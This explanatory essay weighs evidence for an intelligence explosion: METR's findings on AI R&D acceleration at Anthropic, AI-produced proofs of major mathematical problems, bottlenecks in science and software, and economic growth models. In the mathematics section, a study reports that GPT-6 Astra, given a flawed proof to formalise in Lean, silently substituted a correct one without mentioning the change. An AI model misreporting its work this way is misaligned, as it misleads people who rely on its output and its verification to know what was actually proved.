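Such a climb does not require acceleration. Suppose that the odds of success double every two and a half months. A model that starts at 20 per cent has odds of one to four. It scores 50 per cent after five months, 80 per cent after ten, and 94 per cent after fifteen. The score rises fastest in the middle and flattens at the end, though the underlying progress is steady. A saturated test shows that models have passed a certain level and roughly when they did, but the shape of the curve gives little information about whether progress is speeding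 up.

### Why a faster exponential is not yet an explosion

A horizon that doubles every four months instead of every seven is still growing exponentially. An intelligence explosion would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. The change from seven months to four could be the start of that process or a one-time gain from one good idea.

The difference is hard to see early on. Suppose that a model has a horizon of one hour and the first doubling takes four months. On the steady path every later doubling also takes four months, and on the explosive path each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before:

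| Months from the start | Horizon on the steady path | Horizon on the explosive path |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | about 415 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | nearly 4 million hours |
| 40 | about 1,000 hours | infinite |

After a year the two paths differ by about a quarter, far less than METR's margin of error for a single model. After two years the difference would be obvious, provided there were still tasks long enough to measure it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult "to either detect or rule out" in advance.

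METR fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. This is evidence against an explosion being under way before 2025, but most of the coding agents whose effect on research is now disputed came out after the period METR covered. In May 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its performance.

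### How much of AI research AI now does

A trend line doesn't show what is causing it, so researchers have also tried to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. They disagree about what to call this contribution. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out in their METR note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without people. Recursive self-improvement has been happening for years under the loosest of these definitions, but it had not begun at Anthropic as of autumn 2026 under the strictest.

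In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it alone. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

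All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic compiled them from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as acknowledging that no standard method exists and that letting AI judge work that AI produced is risky. A model that rated Claude's contributions too generously would inflate the 26 per cent figure. It would inflate the rise since February much less if the same model rated both months in the same way, so the rise is probably better evidence than the figure itself.

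The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Anthropic also reports that its engineers produce about eight times as much code as before, but says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

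OpenAI wrote in early September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can do a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, which some researchers consider the hardest part of their work.

A test by METR shows how different research is from coding. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1 per cent gain, mostly on ideas that failed. This comes to about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

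METR then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. At the price METR estimated for human work, people could have improved the record by about 4 per cent for that sum. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. The models started from a program that experts had already improved dozens of times, so the easy ideas were gone, but an intelligence explosion would also have to continue after that point.

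Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier than running such tests, but much less reliable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the company's staff survey because it counted missing answers as "no" and because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI took it over completely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests more objective measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people.

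### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

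METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, on tasks with a clear specification. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is the company's own version of the Epoch index. Several estimates draw on much the same data:

| How much faster than before | Where the estimate comes from |
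|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (self-reported) |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (self-reported) |
| 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR, with other reasonable ways of doing the analysis |
| 1.4 times | METR, with models from all developers included |

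The first three figures rise with each publication, but they are not independent evidence that progress keeps getting faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR added newer models that the public had not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

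The figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or its models may be less finely tuned to tests than those of other companies. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind its rivals and overtakes them will improve faster than the field as a whole. Epoch's finding that the best public models gained a steady 14 or 15 points a year also suggests that the field has sped up less than Anthropic has.

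METR had further doubts about its estimate. The index consists of easy-to-check tasks, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved in general. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Both doubts concern the size of the acceleration, and every estimate in the table is still above 1. The estimates also persuaded people who had not expected them. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

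METR was confident that the acceleration did not come simply from Anthropic scaling up training compute faster, one of the explanations Todd had suggested in May. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

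Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

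Bottlenecks could explain the gap even if the employees were right. If AI made 44 per cent of the work 12 times as fast but did not speed up the rest, all the work together would go about 1.7 times as fast. The rest might include waiting for experiments to finish, choosing between research directions, and checking the agents' work.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR wrote that it had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much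 AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, so it may have a reason to exaggerate its progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its share prospectus, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. These statements describe what the company intends and fears, but they don't measure how fast its models are improving. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with private data and wrote that, rather than exaggerating the acceleration, the public version "overall understates" it, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

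### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

METR's finding does not directly contradict the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Their threshold for self-sustaining feedback assumes no growth in the number of researchers or chips, but both have been growing quickly. They cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

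Some of that growth is itself a result of better AI. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already operating within AI companies. Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. The loop can keep progress fast, but it is limited by how quickly people can raise money, build data centres and make chips, so it can't produce the sudden rise that a loop through software alone might.

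The software loop could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, an acceleration that reinforces itself for a while and then stalls. AI is likely to help more with some parts of building a model than with others. Suppose that training requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and that AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls to 55 per cent of the original, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. If AI then cuts the same process to a tenth again, the total falls only to 50.5 per cent, a further efficiency gain of about 9 per cent. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed.

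They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, which takes expensive experiments to test. If so, a company could make rapid progress for a year or two, then find that the remaining problems require work that AI does badly. Even a temporary burst of progress would matter a great deal to people living through it, but its early data would look much like those of an intelligence explosion.

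METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind at Anthropic. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, so it considered even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and it had little confidence in the result. The Anthropic data METR saw on computing power could help answer a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle, whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

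Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need from the companies for a better estimate. The largest gaps are how fast the efficiency of algorithms is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI agents in their own research. METR saw internal figures on most of these subjects at Anthropic, so that company could supply much of what is missing. Until it does, outsiders cannot recalculate the strength of the feedback with data from the period when progress apparently doubled in speed.

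### What an explosion would look like in the data

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled once and will now hold steady, each coming year will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In an intelligence explosion, the first year would bring more than that, and each later year more than the one before, even if chips, staff and spending grew no faster.

Even a few years of rising figures could be misleading while people are still handing research work over to AI. Each task that AI takes over gives research a one-time increase in speed, so the pace would rise as AI's share of the work grew from a quarter to nearly all of it. This could happen even if the returns to research, r, were below 1, in which case progress would have to slow down afterwards.

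The decisive evidence would come after AI was doing almost all the research, when the company could no longer make gains by handing over more human work. If the doubling time kept shrinking while the supply of chips grew no faster than before, better AI would be the only likely cause left. If the doubling time settled at a new value, however short, growth would still be exponential, but faster than before.

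## Whether machine intelligence produces discoveries and economic growth

AI companies can improve their models using only computers, but producing discoveries and economic growth can also require work in the physical world. If a machine works out how to cure a disease, someone must still make the drug and give it to patients. In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but their effect on medicine and the economy was much harder to see.

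### "Thinkism" and the limits on intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's chart, thinks that people who expect a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work. *Thinkism* (Kelly, 2008) is named for the belief that a clever enough thinker can solve any problem by thinking about it. Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Some believers had described an AI that solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and within days receives the parts of a self-assembling nanotechnology. Kelly objected that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so researchers must wait days, months or years to see what a treatment does. He also argued that even vastly smarter physicists would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and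 that a fast simulation helps only after someone has checked it against the real process, which must be observed at its normal speed.

Part of that scenario has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, but no self-assembling nanotechnology has followed. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which supports Kelly's point about data. AlphaFold's success also shows that existing data can contain far more information than people have managed to extract.

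Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he co-founded Anthropic, gives a more detailed account in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he thinks intelligence can run short of partners in the same way. He lists five things that limit what more of it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
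- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- The laws of physics forbid some things outright.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. For example, AI might develop cell tests that replace slow animal experiments. He assumes millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that these copies would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a result he calls the "compressed 21st century". He rejects the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days, which he calls "the Singularity". Even a century of medical progress in a decade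 might be too fast for most people to foresee.

Amodei's estimate depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence. Suppose a discovery takes ten successive experiments, each requiring three months in the laboratory and three months of thought. A human team would finish in five years. If AI did the thinking instantly, the work would still take two and a half years, but with a thousand laboratories, AI systems could run a thousand such projects at once. Amodei is therefore very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year but open to getting 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, even though that is at least as fast on average. The longer period allows time for experiments that depend on earlier results.

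As evidence for a tenfold gain, he argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also thinks many of them could have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to make it a gene-editing tool. However, researchers needed many of those years, and much laboratory work, to find out what the bacterial sequences did, which weakens the example.

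Kelly and Amodei both expect experiments to determine how quickly AI produces discoveries, but they disagree about how many experiments a problem needs and how many can run at once. Kelly told his readers that they could relax, while Amodei expects AI to help defeat most diseases within a decade of its arrival.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no laboratory, so if thinking alone can produce discoveries anywhere, it should do so in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down under them. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model has proved that a smooth flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force pushes on a fluid that starts at rest, and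 the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time.

A group of about 10,000 copies of the model found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. They wrote some 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly a million books' worth of text. OpenAI's researchers also helped by moving agents over from other problems and having another AI tool pool the best ideas of different groups. GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model, then spent 17 hours putting a proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

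Lean's approval covers less than it may seem to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave Astra a false proof, which factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra wrote a correct proof instead, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only the certificate might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

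Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

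On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, or about eleven for each publishable group, and an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. It also revised 14 others. The three withdrawals reflect only errors found within a day, so the full error rate could be higher. A company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math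 problems*.

Larger claims followed in the autumn:

| Result | Announced | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean accepts a proof, but the written proof differs from it |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean accepts many of the proofs; people are still reviewing the rest |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | Lean accepts it, and five outside physicists confirm that the code states the right problem |
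| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent versions of Lean's checker accept it |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | Nobody outside the team has reported checking it |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. He published some 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary proof. The organisation that develops Lean reported "full confidence" in the code a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Someone must still confirm that the statement at the top of the file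 is the Riemann hypothesis, which people can do because the statement is tiny compared with the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found no outsider who had reported doing this check, though it quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs meet neither requirement. If they are right, mathematicians have gained less than the headlines suggest. But an engineer can rely on a true theorem without following its proof, so the objection matters more for the purpose of mathematics than for claims about how much AI can do.

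The practical uses of these theorems are less clear. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's result a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match their measurements. Mathematicians had likewise assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

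OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could have more practical effect. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles made of rules like "A or B or not C" grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices. If it is false, a program could in principle solve a 400-choice puzzle in something like 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, instead of 2⁴⁰⁰. The program could still be too slow to use, because each step might take an enormous fixed amount of time. The result would also not show that P equals NP. Experts had only begun to work out its meaning in the autumn.

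Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because the proof checker Lean can confirm that each intermediate result is correct before the whole proof is finished. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

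### Software

A computer can also check much of a programmer's work, but a program is valuable only if people use it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The gap between coding and releases is about what a bottleneck would produce. Suppose that writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work, releases go up by about 30 per cent. Coding's real share of the work may be different, since the 180 per cent increase in coding assumed here is the top of a range.

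Downloads are also limited by how much time people have to try new programs. The additional releases may also have been less useful than earlier ones. But people now write small programs for their own use and never release them, and download counts miss the value of those programs. The study is therefore good evidence that more code does not bring proportionately more software, but weaker evidence about how much better off users are.

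### Biology and medicine

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying its members had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic said only that Claude had helped. If the group is right, Claude started with the results of years of other people's laboratory work, which Kelly said no amount of thinking could replace. Outsiders could judge Claude's contribution only with a record of what the group told it and what it added.

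Clark told the IMF that researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that drugs designed in large part by AI were already in trials. One such drug is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty patients and the margins of error overlapped. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works, and AI cannot speed up the healing or scarring that the trial would have to measure.

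The Covid-19 vaccines show how little time faster design can save. Scientists at Moderna settled the design of their vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome, so a superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days. Approval of the first Covid-19 vaccines took nine months by Amodei's count, and he thinks it should have taken about two months.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that supports him. To detect an effect reliably, a trial needs about

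16 × (s/d)² patients in each group,

where d is the average benefit and s is the typical variation between patients. If the benefit is a tenth of that variation, the trial needs 1,600 patients in each group. If it is half, 64 are enough. AI that designed much better drugs would therefore shrink the trials as well. It would do less for drugs against ageing, whose benefits take decades to appear. Clark also mentioned AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. These could help with breadth, since more experiments could run at once and through the night, but each would still take its own time.

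### Nordhaus's tests

The economy as a whole may still grow at its old rate even if AI enormously raises output in a few activities. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, examines when growth would instead speed up. Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the rest of the economy.

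Overall growth is an average of growth across industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. If output per worker grows by 10 per cent a year in information industries and 1 per cent elsewhere, the economy grows by about 1.5 per cent when people spend 5 per cent of their money on information, 5.5 per cent when they spend half, and almost 10 per cent when they spend nearly all of it. As information gets cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises, and growth then speeds up. Or they might buy only a little more, as they do when salt gets cheaper, in which case its share falls and growth drifts back towards 1 per cent.

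Nordhaus applied the same idea to production, asking whether computers and other capital can replace workers. If they can, and a singularity is approaching, national statistics should show productivity growth accelerating and the prices of capital goods falling more and more quickly. The share of income that goes to the owners of capital, the share of information technology in the capital stock, and the amount of capital per unit of output should all rise.

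In the version he published in 2021, he concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of the tests were negative, and productivity growth had slowed instead of speeding up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had risen, but so slowly that, if the trends continued, they would take about a century to reach the levels he associates with a singularity.

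Nordhaus's data end before companies put large language models into wide use, so they cannot show the effect of the AI discussed here. His tests would also detect an acceleration late, because national accounts record a new technology only after firms have bought it and learned to use it. An intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might be over before it changed any of his figures. Negative results are therefore good evidence that the economy is not yet accelerating, but they are little help in predicting what it will do in ten years.

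### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose growth model economists now apply to AI research, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. The reasoning is that of a bottleneck in a research project, applied to everything that people produce. If AI does a share s of the economy's tasks and multiplies the output of those tasks by A, while the other tasks stay the same, a simple version of the model gives total output, compared with before, as

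Y = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/A)

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI produced it in unlimited quantities at no cost, total output would rise to 1/0.98 times its current level, a gain of about 2 per cent. If AI multiplied output tenfold in tasks that make up 30 per cent of the economy, total output would rise by about 37 per cent.

In the second example, the share of spending on tasks AI has taken over would also fall from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent, because their price would collapse and people would spend the savings on things that AI had not made cheaper. Nordhaus's tests fail in this outcome. Agriculture went through something similar when machines replaced most farm workers. Food became so cheap that farming is now a small part of a rich country's economy, and further progress in farming barely affects growth.

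The formula assumes that one kind of output is a poor substitute for another, as food is for medical care. Jones has good historical reasons to assume this, since growth in the leading economies stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation in one industry after another. But earlier machines always left most tasks to people, and the formula behaves very differently as s approaches 1.

### The case for explosive growth

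Jones's weak-links assumption implies that free software would raise output by only 2 per cent. It also implies that output would rise tenfold if AI did 90 per cent of all tasks at no cost, and a hundredfold if it did 99 per cent. Moving from 90 to 99 per cent over ten years would therefore mean growth of about 26 per cent a year. Economists who expect explosive growth can accept the assumption and answer that AI will also do the remaining tasks, which are the weak links.

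In 2025, Ege Erdil and his colleagues at Epoch AI published GATE, a model of AI and the world economy. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on chips. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and investors put some of the gain into more chips. Tasks in GATE are also hard to substitute for one another, so the ones AI can't yet do limit growth. Even so, under many of the model's settings, growth rises far above anything on record before AI can do every job.

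The best argument that machine intelligence would speed up economic growth is that it could remove the shortage of workers. Today an economy can build more factories in a few years but needs decades to raise more people, so additional factories eventually have too few workers to run them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, factories could make workers too. Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000 and earns $25,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend half of those earnings on more machine workers, the machine workforce grows by 25 per cent a year and doubles in about three years. This growth requires no new scientific discoveries, although a larger workforce could also do more research.

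The example fails if people remain essential to even a modest share of the work. Each new machine worker would then bring in less money than the one before, because its work would be held up by the same few people, and growth would slow. Jones accepts that automating every task could lead to explosive growth, but he doubts that the last tasks will be automated quickly. In GATE, that speed depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate them. Nobody has measured this, so GATE's result depends on a guess about machines that do not exist yet.

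Both sides expect the present pattern of large gains in coding and small gains in finished products, so the study by Demirer and his colleagues doesn't settle which side is right. Economists would learn more by measuring the share of all paid work, weighted by wages, that AI completes without a person, and by counting physical work such as nursing, plumbing and construction separately. If that share kept rising quickly after AI had taken over most office tasks, Erdil and his colleagues would probably be right. If it stalled, and the wages of plumbers and nurses rose while the price of anything made on a computer fell towards zero, the economy would resemble Jones's chain.

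Earnings per machine would provide another test. If companies installed several times as many AI systems and robots and each still earned about as much as before, people would not be the limiting factor. Falling earnings would mean that a bottleneck was limiting what the machines could produce.

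## Whether the religious comparison counts against the prediction

The religious comparison concerns the people who expect a singularity, whereas AI test scores, proofs and growth figures bear directly on whether one will happen. Some critics still treat the comparison as a reason to reject the prediction. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Thelot argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI resemble the failed prophecies of the past, and infers that they matter less to policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

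### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the creation story in Genesis, but that resemblance had no bearing on how the universe began. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from a hot early universe, and most cosmologists came to accept that Lemaître had been broadly right.

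Defenders of the singularity say that their critics make Hoyle's mistake. The novelist Ken MacLeod had called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and Steven Kaas rejected the label in "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", a post on his blog Black Belt Bayesian. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, by a pseudonymous enthusiast, Singularity Utopia (2011), compares the critics' reasoning to saying that a car is a cheetah because both are fast. The post adds that nobody calls heart transplants miracles, even though they give people longer lives.

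People have always wanted to escape death, so anyone who thought a technology could end death would describe something like heaven, whether or not the technology worked. The resemblance to religion is therefore about as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false, so it is almost no evidence either way.

Singularity Utopia goes too far, however, in claiming that the idea rests "wholly on logic and rationality". The post's author wrote for a website called Singularity-2045. A Facebook group with nearly the same name asked its members to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of every month, and told them that greater awareness would bring the event sooner. That looks much like a ritual. The resemblance is a reason not to count the members' confidence as evidence that the singularity will happen, though it still doesn't show that the singularity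 won't.

### When a wish explains a belief

Critics can make a better argument by questioning why people expect a singularity. Most people can't check the arguments about AI for themselves, so they rely partly on the fact that well-informed people expect one. If those well-informed people would expect it anyway because they want to live forever, their expectation is weaker evidence for a singularity, though it isn't evidence against one.

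Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much weaker the evidence becomes:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will begin by 2035, which is odds of one to nine. A clear-sighted expert would predict the explosion 80 per cent of the time if it were coming and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, so the prediction multiplies the odds by 4. A wishful expert would predict it just as often if it were coming, but 70 per cent of the time if it were not, so the prediction multiplies the odds by only 8/7. If the reader also sees a measurement, such as a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, and it had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if an explosion is coming and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, it multiplies the odds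 by 6.

| What the reader learns | Chance of an explosion by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| A wishful expert predicts it | 11% |
| A clear-sighted expert predicts it | 31% |
| The measurement alone | 40% |
| The measurement and the wishful expert's prediction | 43% |
| The measurement and the clear-sighted expert's prediction | 73% |

The reader's estimate falls from 31 per cent to 11 per cent when they discover that the expert was wishful. Ten wishful experts who reached their views independently would together count for slightly less than one clear-sighted expert, and ten who all got the idea from the same book would count for even less. But the discovery cannot lower the estimate below the 10 per cent the reader started with, and it doesn't affect the measurement.

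The starting figure of 10 per cent is too high, however, if the reader chose it because the singularity is so widely discussed, and people discuss it because it resembles a familiar story. Measurements also depend on people, who can choose flattering tests or leave out disappointing results. Wishful thinking is more likely to affect Anthropic's ratings of its own work than an outside evaluator's timed tests. Evidence that the person who made a measurement hopes to live forever is only a reason to check it, and the critic still has to find something wrong with the measurement itself.

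### Distorted judgement on all sides

According to Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, the sociologist James Hughes accepts that transhumanism has religious roots, although he was a director of the World Transhumanist Association. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes describes transhumanism as a modern expression of ancient hopes for a transformed body and society. Before the Enlightenment, people could express those hopes only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practice.

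Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, argues that millennial habits of thought can distort judgement even without religion. He gives revolutionary socialism and fascism as examples of movements that claimed to be scientific but made millennial promises. Such habits can make people overestimate or underestimate a danger, or become fatalistic about it. People who think history guarantees a good outcome may see no need to make AI safe, while those who are certain of disaster may see no point in trying.

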